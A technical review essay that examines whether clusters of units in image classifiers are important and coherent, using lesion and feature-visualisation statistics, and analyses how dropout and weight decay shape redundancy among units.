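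Clusters can also differ in importance without any division into sub-tasks. Suppose channels contribute to accuracy additively, with the four channels in one cluster contributing 0.5 points each, the four in another 0.25 points each, and the four in the third nothing. Removing the clusters then lowers accuracy by 2, 1 and 0 points, and removing a random group lowers it by 1 point on average. The Fisher statistic is about 1.5 and the effect measure is 0.78. The clustering has only separated strong units from weak ones, and the random groups can't correct for this because they match a subcluster only in size and layer.

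### Importance in trained networks

Hod and colleagues measured importance in five kinds of network, not counting the unregularised VGGs they trained for comparison. The two smallest, both trained on MNIST, are fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels. The third kind is a regularised VGG trained on CIFAR-10. The two largest are VGG-16 and ResNet-18, both pretrained on ImageNet. Figures for the first three kinds are averages over five trained copies, and those for the ImageNet networks come from a single copy of each. Each cell gives the Fisher statistic, followed by the effect measure.

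| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, layer by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 2.05 / 1.06 | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.69 / 0.93 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10 / 0.81 | 1.73 / 1.08 | 1.46 / 0.94 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.15 / 0.81 | 1.40 / 0.93 | 1.56 / 0.96 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 2.15 / 1.17 | 1.89 / 1.13 | 1.66 / 1.06 |
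| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.29 / 0.97 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 1.31 / 0.98 |

(For the last ResNet-18 effect measure, Hod and colleagues print 0.983 in one table and 0.971 in another.)

All 20 Fisher statistics are above 0.98, and 19 are statistically significant. The exception is the layer-by-layer weight clustering of the small convolutional networks (p = 0.063). In every kind of network tested, unusually important subclusters are therefore more common than expected by chance.

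The effect measures are much less uniform. Only seven of the 20 are above 1, five of them by more than two standard errors, a common allowance for sampling error. Six are more than two standard errors below 1. Filan therefore concludes that the clusterings find an unusual number of highly important groups, but that the groups aren't necessarily more important on average. In their workshop paper, Casper and colleagues describe image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", which is a stronger claim than these lesion results support.

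#### The networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The weight clusters of the fully connected MNIST networks have some of the highest scores in the table. Filan and colleagues had found that comparable networks, trained without a regulariser or pruning, divide slightly more cleanly than shuffled versions. The VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 don't divide more cleanly than their shuffled versions, and their weight clusters also score lower. But these networks also differ in architecture, data and training, so the comparison can't show that a cleaner division makes clusters more important. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues tried to produce a cleaner division directly, by adding a loss term that discourages clusters from interacting. They studied convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, among other models, and found no more task specialisation in the more clustered models.

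The two summaries conflict most for the CIFAR-10 VGGs. Their network-wide weight clusters have a Fisher statistic of 1.50 but an effect measure of 0.68, so some subclusters rank very high while removing many others does little damage. The 12-channel layer with strong, medium and useless channels gave similar figures, 1.5 and 0.78. The VGGs may therefore contain groups of nearly idle channels alongside groups of strong ones. Or some clusters may hold complete sets of copies, which makes removing them disastrous, while others hold only part of a set and can be removed without effect. A network with some tolerant and some fragile specialised groups would fit the figures equally well.

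The layer-by-layer weight clustering of the same VGGs gives a weaker result than its p value of 0.021 suggests, since that value corresponds to an average of about 0.24 across the five networks. The result also depends on the number of clusters. When Hod and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 8 and 12 clusters instead of 16, the Fisher statistic for this method was 1.03 and 1.05, barely above chance.

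The other three methods stayed clearly above 0.98 with every number of clusters. For network-wide weight clusters, the Fisher statistic fell from 1.85 with eight clusters to 1.63 with 12 and 1.50 with 16, and the effect measure fell from 0.91 to 0.74 and 0.68. Redundancy could explain this decline, because a finer division is more likely to split a set of copies between clusters, leaving each cluster dispensable. Splitting a group of different detectors that can partly replace one another could have the same effect. The standard errors are also large, at 0.10 for the effect measure with eight clusters and 0.07 with 16.

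#### VGG-16 and ResNet-18

VGG-16 provides the strongest evidence of importance, with all four of its effect measures at least three standard errors above 1. Because the formula is concave, the average ratio x/m must be at least 1.13 for the lowest of these measures and at least 1.52 for the highest, which is for the network-wide weight clusters. Removing these clusters therefore does at least 50% more damage, on average, than removing random groups.

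Sorting strong units from weak ones can't easily explain this. If contributions added up and the clusters of a layer were equal in size, removing a cluster would do as much damage on average as removing a random group, and variation among clusters would push the effect measure below 1. A value above 1 could still arise if the strongest units were in the smallest clusters. Otherwise, the damage must grow more than proportionally with the number of units a cluster loses, as it does in the lower rows of the 12-channel table. VGG-16 appears to tolerate losing a few units from each of several clusters better than losing one whole cluster. Either copies or different detectors that can partly replace one another would produce this tolerance. Clusters in which every member is indispensable would have the opposite effect, so they can't be typical of this network.

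In ResNet-18, all four effect measures lie between 0.93 and 0.98, within two standard errors of 1. Its Fisher statistics of about 1.3 would result if roughly one subcluster in eight always ranked first and the rest ranked at random. The p values make the result look stronger than it is. The layer-by-layer correlation clustering has a lower Fisher statistic than the network-wide weight clustering (1.31 against 1.42), but a much smaller p value (5 × 10⁻¹⁰ against 3 × 10⁻⁴) because its test combines many more subclusters. Important groups are more common than chance would produce, but the typical group is about as important as a random one.

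The difference between the two networks may come from their architecture. A ResNet has skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so information can bypass lesioned units. Each block adds a correction to a running total, and if these corrections roughly add up, the 12-channel example predicts an effect measure near 1. This remains a conjecture, because comparing one pretrained copy of each network can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

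#### Weight clusters and correlation clusters

Hod and colleagues' first argument against redundancy as the whole explanation compares correlation clusters with weight clusters. They think correlation clusters capture redundancy more readily, so if importance were due only to redundancy, correlation clusters should be more important. In VGG-16, however, the weight clusters are more important, with Fisher statistics of 2.54 and 2.15, compared with 1.89 and 1.66 for the correlation clusters. Weight clusters also score higher in the fully connected MNIST networks. Correlation clusters score higher in the small convolutional networks, and neither type scores consistently higher in the CIFAR-10 VGGs and ResNet-18.

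This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the redundancy explanation. A cluster of copies is important when it contains every copy the network could fall back on, and weight clusters can also meet this condition because copies share their connections. Correlation clusters may contain more redundant units in total but still miss the last copy of a detector, so removing them does little damage. The argument requires a count of the copies inside and outside each kind of cluster, but Hod and colleagues infer the difference from how the graphs are built instead of measuring it.

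## Coherence: what shared responses show

Lesioning a cluster shows how much the network depends on it, but not whether its units have anything in common. Hod and colleagues test for this with three measures of coherence. Two, the visualisation score and the output entropy, use an artificial image optimised to excite the subcluster. The third, class range, uses the same lesions as the importance measures. As with importance, they compare the results with those for random groups and summarise them with the same two statistics.

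### Visualisation score

Feature visualisation is a technique for finding out what a unit responds to. It typically starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step in whichever direction raises the unit's activation. Hod and colleagues apply it to a whole subcluster, using 100 steps per image, and record the total activation they reach:

visualisation score = |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i before the ReLU. For a channel, |aᵢ| stands for the L1 norm of its grid. A high score counts as evidence of coherence.

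This score is higher when units respond to the same pattern. In a constructed example, three linear units each have a weight vector of length 1, and only images of length 1 are allowed. If the units are identical, the best image matches their shared weights, each activation is 1, and the score is 3. If their weight vectors are at right angles, so that they have no pattern in common, the best image matches each one only partly, each activation is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, and the score is 1.73.

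Reversing the sign of one of the three identical units changes its activation from 1 to −1 but leaves the score at 3, because the formula adds absolute values. The reversed unit therefore counts the same as an identical one, although after the ReLU it is never active on the same image as the other two.

Three units of this kind can score at most 3, and only copies (allowing for sign) reach that score. But different detectors can come close. If the cosine between each pair of weight vectors is c, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no overlap, the score is √(3 + 6c), which is 2.79 for c = 0.8. A group with copies can also have the same score as a group without them. For example, two copies and an unrelated third unit score √5 ≈ 2.24, and so do three different detectors with c = 1/3. A high score therefore shows that units respond to related patterns, but not whether they are copies.

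The score also depends on how strongly units respond. Three unrelated units with weight vectors of length 2 score 3.46, which is higher than the score for three identical units with vectors of length 1. A clustering that only separated strong units from weak ones would produce some unusually high scores, even if no two units shared a feature.

Hod and colleagues report visualisation scores for the two kinds of MNIST network, the regularised VGGs, and two pretrained ImageNet networks (VGG-16 and VGG-19). Each cell gives the Fisher statistic and then the effect measure.

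| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, layer by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.32 / 1.00 | 1.21 / 1.02 | 1.34 / 1.02 | 1.36 / 1.03 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 1.00 | 1.09 / 0.93 | 1.05 / 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 2.34 / 1.33 | 2.67 / 1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 / 1.04 | 1.90 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.07 | 1.85 / 1.06 |
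| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 / 1.06 | 2.23 / 1.10 | 1.87 / 1.05 | 2.01 / 1.08 |

Fifteen of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant, but none of those for the small convolutional networks are. This contradicts Hod and colleagues' statement that they found evidence of coherence by this measure in every network. The correlation clusters in the small convolutional networks score more than ten standard errors below 1 on the effect measure, so a single image typically can't excite one of these clusters as much as it could a random group of neurons.

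The correlation clusters of the CIFAR-10 VGGs score highest. On average, a single image can excite these clusters about twice as strongly as random groups, and the result barely changes with 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16. Units that duplicate each other would produce this pattern, but part of it comes from the method. The algorithm grouped these units because their activations rise and fall together on real images, so it is not very surprising that one artificial image can excite them all.

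Weight clusters are a fairer test because they don't depend on images. In both ImageNet networks they do about as well as correlation clusters, and the layer-by-layer weight clusters of VGG-19 have the highest Fisher statistic of the eight ImageNet results. The typical advantage is modest, though. Effect measures between 1.04 and 1.10 in these networks correspond to roughly 9% to 22% more activation than a random group. Some advantage is expected because the units in a weight cluster take input from the same channels in the preceding layer, so an image that excites those channels will tend to excite the whole group. This would happen whether the units were copies or different detectors built from the same inputs.

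In the CIFAR-10 VGGs, the layer-by-layer weight clusters score no better than chance. The network-wide weight clusters have a high Fisher statistic and a low effect measure, as they did for importance. A mixture of strong and nearly idle clusters would explain both results. Copies split between clusters would not explain the low visualisation scores, because the copies would still respond to the same image.

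### Output entropy

The second measure passes the optimised image through the whole network and looks at its answer. The last step of a classifier, called the softmax, turns its outputs into probabilities p₁ to pₙ for the n classes. The entropy of these probabilities measures how widely they are spread:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

With ten classes, equal probabilities give an entropy of 2.30. A probability of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives 0.50. If an image that excites a subcluster also makes the network assign most of the probability to a single class, Hod and colleagues consider the subcluster coherent with respect to that class. For entropy, an effect measure below 1 indicates coherence.

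Copies of the same detector can produce either high or low entropy. If a subcluster contains four copies of a tyre detector, it might produce an image full of tyres, to which the network assigns about equal probability of "car" and "truck", giving an entropy of 0.69. Detectors for tyres, car doors, windscreens and number plates might instead produce an image that the network classifies as "car" with high probability. But four copies of a beak detector could produce an image classified as "bird" with equally high probability.

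The results are close to chance. Only four of the 20 Fisher statistics reach significance, three of them in the fully connected MNIST networks, and the highest is 1.23. In the ImageNet networks, every effect measure lies between 0.99 and 1.01. The regularised VGGs vary more, from 0.93 for the layer-by-layer correlation clusters to 1.12 for the network-wide weight clusters. Images optimised for these weight clusters leave the network less certain of the class than images optimised for random groups do.

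### Class range

Class range asks whether a lesion harms some classes more than others. For each class, Hod and colleagues measure how far the lesion lowers accuracy on test images of that class, and then calculate

class range = largest fall − smallest fall

If a lesion lowers accuracy by 30 points for cars, 12 for trucks and 1 for each other class, the class range is 29. The range is zero if the lesion lowers accuracy by 5 points for every class.

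The earlier 12-channel layer can illustrate specialisation by class. Suppose the network has three classes, each of the three clusters serves a different class, and a class fails completely if any of its four channels is missing. Lesioning a cluster destroys one class and spares the other two, so the class range takes its largest possible value, set here to 1. A random lesion of four channels hits all three clusters in 288 of the 495 cases, so all three classes fail and the range is 0. In the other 207 cases, at least one class survives and the range is 1. The average range for random lesions is 207/495 ≈ 0.42, which gives an effect measure of 2/(1 + 0.42) ≈ 1.41.

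This arrangement scored only 0.56 for importance, but class range detects it by measuring how the damage is spread across classes. Other arrangements also score above 1. The effect measure is 1.42 if each channel contributes a quarter of its class's accuracy, and 1.99 if the four channels are copies and any one is enough. Copies therefore raise class range when they serve a single class. With ten classes and ten clusters of four, the strict arrangement scores exactly 1, because a random lesion of four channels always leaves some class undamaged.

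The measured values do fall below 1. Each cell again gives the Fisher statistic and the effect measure.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, layer by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.91 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.68 | 1.00 / 0.65 | 1.03 / 0.69 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.84 / 0.53 | 0.94 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.63 |
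| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.27 / 0.69 | 0.97 / 0.68 | 1.03 / 0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.49 / 0.79 | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.88 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.13 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.97 |

Variation among subclusters lowers the effect measure, so the ResNet-18 values are compatible with no difference between clusters and random groups. The VGG-16 result is clearer because its Fisher statistics are far below 0.98, which means that its clusters consistently rank low. Lesioning them lowers overall accuracy more than lesioning random groups does, but it spreads the damage more evenly across the classes, so most of these clusters are not specialised for a single class.

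The low values don't rule out specialisation by visual feature. Suppose the 12-channel layer serves four classes, and the first cluster contains four curve detectors, the second four texture detectors and the third four colour detectors. Each class uses one detector from each cluster, and each detector contributes a third of that class's accuracy. Lesioning a cluster then reduces every class's accuracy by a third, so the class range is zero, whereas most random lesions affect the classes unevenly. The effect measure is 0, the lowest possible value, although every cluster specialises in one kind of feature. Hod and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that the clusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks, but not class-specific ones.

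They also write that the class-specific measures were significant in almost no conditions. The exceptions for class range are the two weight clusterings of the CIFAR-10 VGGs, with Fisher statistics of 2.12 and 1.27. The first is doubtful evidence of specialisation by class, despite its high Fisher statistic, because its effect measure is only 0.41. A subcluster that ranks first must score at least 1 on the effect measure, so at most about 41% of the subclusters can have ranked first. If 41% did, they would contribute about 1.5 to the Fisher statistic, and the rest must have ranked better than chance while scoring almost nothing on the effect measure. This can happen only if most random lesions have a tiny class range and a few have a very large one, which pulls up the mean.

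Lesioning a cluster can produce a very large class range even if its units don't serve a particular class. Suppose a lesion damages a network so badly that it answers "frog" to every image. If accuracy was 85% for every class, it rises by 15 points for frogs and falls by 85 for every other class, so the class range is 100. Some of the high class-range ranks in the CIFAR-10 VGGs may reflect this kind of general damage, since the same clusters also rank high on importance.

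### How far optimised images can be trusted

Most of the evidence for coherence comes from the visualisation score, which depends on images unlike anything in the training data, so it may not describe how units respond to photographs.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet. They used images optimised for units in its last layer because each of these units stands for a known class. If an image optimised for the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured similarity with Spearman correlations, scaled so that 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The similarity between optimised images and photographs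 of the same class was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in its low-level features, but they object that the mismatch extends to middle layers, which supposedly detect object parts. However, they tested only the output units of a single network. Hod and colleagues optimise images for groups of hidden units, where the size of the problem could be different.

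The same paper also includes a theoretical argument that an optimised image shows at most where a unit's response is highest, which reveals little about its response elsewhere. For example, one unit might respond to a pixel in proportion to its brightness, while another stays at zero until the pixel is 90% bright and then rises steeply to the same maximum. A white pixel is the optimal image for both, but at half brightness the first is at half its maximum and the second is at zero. Geirhos and colleagues prove that even someone who knows a unit's highest and lowest points exactly cannot, in general, predict its response to a new image. Apart from constant functions, prediction is always possible for only one class they consider, straight-line functions of a single input. They also built networks whose visualisations show arbitrary patterns while their behaviour on photographs hardly changes.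 They advise using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and combining it with other methods, such as using real images.

Optimisation can also push activations far beyond their normal values. Filan found an extreme case in a network that predicts the reward in a video game. Starting from one hand-edited scene, 128 optimisation steps raised the predicted reward from 9.8 to 1,217 and filled nearly the whole picture with random-looking pixels. Subclusters might reach a high visualisation score through such patterns, and the score would then be weak evidence of how they respond to cars or birds.

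More recent work suggests that optimised images can point to the right kind of feature even when they grossly exaggerate it. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied the technique to a model that predicts brain activity from images. For a brain area that responds to faces, the optimised images produced about four times as much predicted activity as a photograph of a face. Yet across the areas of the visual system, the images became larger in scale and more complex in the order that neuroscientists had already established.

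The way the image is optimised also matters. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimisation often produces fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples, images altered to fool a network. Randomly rotating, scaling and cropping the image after each step gave results consistent with real examples of the same concept. That study optimised for directions across many units, not for single units or clusters. Hod and colleagues used similar safeguards. They shifted, rotated, scaled and padded the images for the ImageNet networks, but only shifted and scaled them for the smaller ones. The CIFAR-10 VGGs, which have the highest visualisation scores, had the weaker safeguards.

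Output entropy is more exposed to artefacts, because it depends on how the whole network processes the image. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimised images for the class units of a ResNet-50 and tested how the same network classified them. With a standard method, the network assigned only 21.3% of the images to the class they had been optimised for. If an image optimised for a class is so often misclassified, an image optimised for a hidden subcluster is a poor guide to the classes that subcluster helps the network recognise. The near-chance entropy results are therefore weak evidence against specialisation by class, and the argument against it has to depend mostly on the lesion results.

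Görgün and colleagues propose a different method, which matches the distribution of features in the generated image to that in real images instead of maximising activation. ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of the generated images correctly, and the 58 participants in a study found them easier to understand than those of earlier methods. The method can't simply replace the visualisation score, however, because it doesn't search for the highest total activation a group can reach.

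Comparing clusters with random groups removes part of the problem, because the ranks and the effect measure would stay the same if optimisation exaggerated every group's activation by the same factor. But some groups may be more sensitive to artefacts than others, and the comparison can't correct for that. Correlation clusters have some independent support because the algorithm formed them from responses to real images, whereas the only evidence that weight clusters are coherent comes from optimised images. Comparing the total activation of weight clusters with that of random groups on ordinary test images would provide a check, although clusters of copies would also do well on that test.

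## What dropout and weight decay do to the division of work among units

Copies of a detector can raise a cluster's scores for both importance and coherence, so it matters how readily training produces them. The common premise that dropout and weight decay both encourage redundancy is more accurate for dropout, which penalises a feature less when it is spread over several units. Weight decay can encourage copies, discourage them or leave their number undetermined, depending on which weights the penalty covers and how the copies connect to the rest of the network.

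### The penalty that dropout adds

Suppose an output is the weighted sum w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ of a layer's activations, and the training loss is its squared error against a target t. Dropout sets each activation to zero with probability p. A common version also multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average output the same, so no correction is needed at test time.

Unit i then contributes 0 with probability p and wᵢaᵢ/(1 − p) otherwise. Its average contribution is still wᵢaᵢ, but the contribution now has a variance of p/(1 − p) · wᵢ²aᵢ². Because the random draws are independent, the variances add up:

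expected squared error = (t − w₁a₁ − … − wₘaₘ)² + p/(1 − p) · (w₁²a₁² + … + wₘ²aₘ²)

The first term is the error without dropout. The second acts like a training penalty on large individual contributions.

If a single unit contributes 1 and p is 0.5, the penalty is 1. Four copies that contribute 0.25 each give the same output, but their penalty is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Spreading a feature over n equal copies divides the penalty by n. The single unit's output jumps between 0 and 2 during training, whereas four copies are rarely all dropped at once.

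A layer has a limited number of units, so each extra copy of one feature leaves fewer units for the others. Suppose eight units carry two features, which contribute 3 and 1 to the output. With four copies of each, the penalty at p = 0.5 is 9/4 + 1/4 = 2.5. With six copies of the first and two of the second, it is 9/6 + 1/2 = 2, the lowest possible value. Every unit then contributes 0.5, and the feature with the larger contribution has more copies.

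But the penalty depends on the size of the contributions, not on whether the units are alike. If detectors for tyres, windscreens, doors and headlights each supply a quarter of the evidence for "car" in a photograph that shows all four parts, the penalty is also 0.25. Dropout therefore encourages a network to spread its evidence over many units, whether or not they are copies of each other.

The derivation assumes a plain weighted sum and squared error, whereas image classifiers output probabilities. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out an approximate penalty for logistic regression, a two-class classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability q:

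penalty ≈ ½ · p/(1 − p) · sum over all images and features of q(1 − q) · w²a²

The new factor, q(1 − q), is 0.25 when the classifier gives each class a 50% probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%. The pressure to spread evidence is therefore roughly 25 times weaker in the second case, although the approximation tends to be too low there.

A feature also adds to this penalty only on images where it is active, so a detector that is inactive on most images can keep a large weight with little penalty, provided the classifier is confident whenever the detector responds. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. On examples where an informative feature was active, dropout reached an accuracy of 73%, compared with 66% for L2 regularisation. Over all test examples,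 the gap was smaller, at 55% against 53%. Dropout is therefore compatible with units that specialise in a few classes. Wager and colleagues also point out that dropout favours rare features that work together with others to give confident predictions, which doesn't fit the simple view that dropout prevents co-adaptation.

### Equal influence without copies

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, extended the analysis to networks with a hidden layer, where both the incoming and outgoing weights can change. They studied linear networks, which have no ReLU, and assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The dropout penalty is then

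penalty = p/(1 − p) · sum over hidden units of (incoming norm)² × (outgoing norm)²

Mianjy and colleagues proved that in any solution with the lowest possible total loss, the length (norm) of a hidden unit's incoming weight vector times that of its outgoing weight vector is the same for every hidden unit. They call such a network equalised. In their experiments, with hidden layers of 20 and 80 units, these products became equal during training, and did so faster at higher dropout rates.

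Units can have equal influence without being redundant, as a small example shows. A linear network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, and its correct outputs are 3x₁ and x₂. The obvious solution gives each input its own hidden unit, with norm products of 3 and 1. At p = 0.5 the penalty is 9 + 1 = 10. Alternatively, each hidden unit can compute a different mix of the inputs, one (√3x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the other (√3x₁ − x₂)/√2. With suitable outgoing weights the outputs are still correct, both norm products are 2, and the penalty falls to 4 + 4 = 8.

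Dropout has stopped each of these two hidden units from specialising in a single input, but it has not made them redundant, because neither can be recovered from the other.

A high dropout rate can even remove features. At p = 0.5, the solution with the lowest total loss in this example ignores x₂. Both hidden units respond only to x₁, so they are copies, and the outputs are 2x₁ and 0. At p = 0.1, the network keeps both features, with outputs of 2.8x₁ and 0.8x₂, and each hidden unit responds to a mixture of the two. Mianjy and colleagues describe this effect as dropout favouring low-rank weight matrices. The network computes fewer independent features, and if the hidden layer has more units than features, some units are linearly redundant.

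Their proofs cover a single linear hidden layer and average over dropout's random draws. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that there was still little theory of training without this averaging, even for simple models.

### Condensation

In networks with ReLU or similar activation functions, researchers have looked for copies by comparing the directions of units' incoming weight vectors. If two ReLU units have weight vectors (including biases) that point the same way, one's activation is always a fixed multiple of the other's. Training can gather many units around a few directions, a process called condensation, which leads directly to redundancy.

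A constructed example shows why dropout should make units share work. Suppose a network with two hidden ReLU units has to output 2 for both a black pixel (0) and a white pixel (1). If one unit handles black and the other white, their contributions to the two images are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the dropout penalty at p = 0.5, summed over the images, is 4 + 4 = 8. If both units contribute 1 to both images, the penalty is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Zhang and Xu (2022) argue more generally in *Implicit regularization of dropout* that, for any pair of units whose outputs must add up to a given target, the penalty is lowest when both outputs are proportional to the target, and so to each other.

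Zhang and Xu tested the idea on networks with 1,000 hidden units and one input. They chose large starting weights, which normally keep units close to their initial directions. The units did stay there without dropout, but with it, those that still affected the output gathered around a few directions. When the researchers trained a network without dropout until it fitted the data and then introduced dropout, the network moved from that solution to a condensed one. Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly, without randomly switching units off, had the same effect.

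Noise of another kind did not. Training on only two examples at a time makes each step erratic, but it caused no significant condensation.

The evidence from larger networks is more limited. Zhang and Xu trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and counted how many directions they needed for every filter in a layer to have a cosine above 0.95 with at least one of them. In the two layers they report, networks trained with dropout needed fewer directions relative to the number of filters. This suggests more near-copies, though two filters with different directions can still respond alike on real images if their inputs are correlated. Their proof covers only networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a one-dimensional input. It shows that if two units switch on in the same direction but at different points between the same two neighbouring training examples, a small change can lower the penalty without affecting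 the fit.

### Dropping positions or whole channels

A convolutional channel is a grid of activations, so there are two ways to apply dropout to it. Element-wise dropout randomly keeps or drops each activation separately, while channel-wise dropout keeps or drops the whole grid. The difference matters for redundancy because only channel-wise dropout regularly deprives the next layer of everything a channel detects.

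Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at all nine positions that a 3×3 filter reads, and the filter gives each a weight of 1/9. Under channel-wise dropout with p = 0.5, all nine activations are dropped together and the penalty is 1. A second copy of the channel would lower it to 0.5. Under element-wise dropout, the nine contributions vary independently, so the penalty is 9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11, and a second copy would lower it to about 0.06. The nine positions act as partial copies of one another, so the pressure to copy the channel is nine times weaker. But if the channel is active at just one of the nine positions, the two kinds of dropout have the same penalty.

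Chen, Gautier and Aydore (2020), in *DropCluster*, describe the same effect as a weakness of ordinary dropout. Neighbouring positions in a channel are often correlated, so information about a dropped position still reaches the next layer through its neighbours. Researchers have proposed several remedies. DropBlock removes a square region of the grid, and SpatialDropout removes whole channels. DropCluster itself groups correlated positions within each channel and drops a group at a time. (These groups consist of positions, not units, and have nothing to do with the clusters of Filan and his collaborators.)

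Hod and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 VGGs with a 2015 recipe by Liu and Deng. They call its regulariser only "dropout", and Filan and colleagues mention a separate rate for each layer. Neither group specifies whether the dropout was element-wise or channel-wise, but element-wise is much more likely because it is the ordinary form and the channel-wise version has its own name. If it was element-wise, dropout probably pushed most of the convolutional layers only weakly towards duplicate units.

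The pressure should grow with depth. A VGG repeatedly halves the height and width of its grids, so for a 32×32 image the last convolutional layers have only 2×2 positions. A filter there reads at most four positions per channel, so this can weaken the pressure by at most a factor of four. Chen and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions tend to resemble one another less in deeper layers. In fully connected layers each unit has a single activation, so ordinary dropout removes a dropped unit's entire output.

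Dropout rates often add to this difference. Filan and colleagues used a rate of 0.25 in the convolutional layers of their small convolutional networks and 0.5 in the fully connected layers. Since p/(1 − p) is 0.33 for the first rate and 1 for the second, the penalty on equal contributions was three times as strong in the fully connected layers, without counting any difference between positions and channels.

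### What copies cost under weight decay

Unlike dropout, weight decay does not switch units off at random, so a copy of a unit has no value as a backup during training. Its effect on copying depends on whether n copies need a larger sum of squared weights than one unit does, which in turn depends on how many consecutive penalised weights each copy needs of its own.

Suppose first that the penalty covers only outgoing weights. One unit with an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 has a penalty of 1 (leaving out the factor λ). Four copies with outgoing weights of 0.25 produce the same output with a penalty of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. With n copies, the penalty falls to 1/n, as with dropout. Wager and colleagues found that in linear regression, dropout is equivalent to an L2 penalty on features rescaled to the same size.

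Weight decay usually also applies to incoming weights. A ReLU unit's effect on the output is proportional to its incoming norm r times its outgoing weight a. For a fixed product c, the penalty a² + r² is smallest when a and r are equal, which makes it 2c. If n copies of the unit split the effect equally, each has a product of c/n and a minimum penalty of 2c/n, so the total is 2c for any n.

Copies become more expensive if each has a path of its own through several layers. A chain of L weights with product c has the smallest sum of squares when all its weights are equal to c^(1/L), which gives L · c^(2/L). If n separate chains each supply c/n, the total is

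n · L · (c/n)^(2/L) = n^(1 − 2/L) · L · c^(2/L)

Splitting one path into n therefore multiplies the penalty by n^(1 − 2/L). The same formula covers the first two cases, with L = 1 and L = 2:

| Penalised weights on each path (L) | Penalty for two copies, relative to one | Penalty for four copies, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (outgoing weight only) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 (incoming and outgoing) | 1 | 1 |
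| 3 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

Copies of a unit in a real network rarely have separate paths, and if they share connections, the extra weight-decay penalty disappears. Take a network with two hidden layers and four copies of a unit in each. If every copy in the first layer connects to every copy in the second, the network can use weights of 1/2 into the first layer, 1/4 between the layers and 1/2 out of the second. The squared weights then add up to 1 in each set of connections (4 incoming, 16 middle and 4 outgoing), for a total of 3. A single path with three weights of 1 has the same total and the same output. Four separate paths would have a total of about 4.76, which is 1.59 times as much.

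 Weight decay thus discourages separate copies but not copies that share all their connections.

The black and white pixel example shows how the two regularisers differ. The table gives the dropout penalty at p = 0.5, summed over both images, and the smallest possible sum of squared weights, including biases.

| How the hidden units produce an output of 2 for both pixels | Dropout penalty | Sum of squared weights |
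|---|---|---|
| One unit does all the work | 8 | 4 |
| Two copies do half each | 4 | 4 |
| One unit handles black, the other white | 8 | 9.7 |

Only dropout favours two copies over one unit. Weight decay discourages dividing the work, because two different detectors need larger weights than one that serves both images. This task doesn't require the work to be divided, though. If the correct output were 2 for both black and white but 0 for grey, no single ReLU unit could produce it, and the network would need at least two different detectors under either regulariser.

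Batch normalisation complicates these calculations because it rescales each channel's output, so a filter can shrink without changing what the channel passes on. If batch normalisation follows every convolutional layer, all the filters can shrink together without changing the network's output. The sum of squared filter weights then no longer measures how large the weights must be to produce a feature, and none of the values of L in the table applies directly.

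### How weight decay aligns units and silences filters

Training can produce copies of units even when copies don't lower the weight decay penalty. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 200 hidden ReLU units on four data points, again with large starting weights. The network fitted the data within about 450 epochs (passes through the training data), while its units still pointed in many directions. The units' effects on the output then shrank until about epoch 16,000. The directions gathered into tight groups only after that, and the groups were clearly visible by epoch 80,000.

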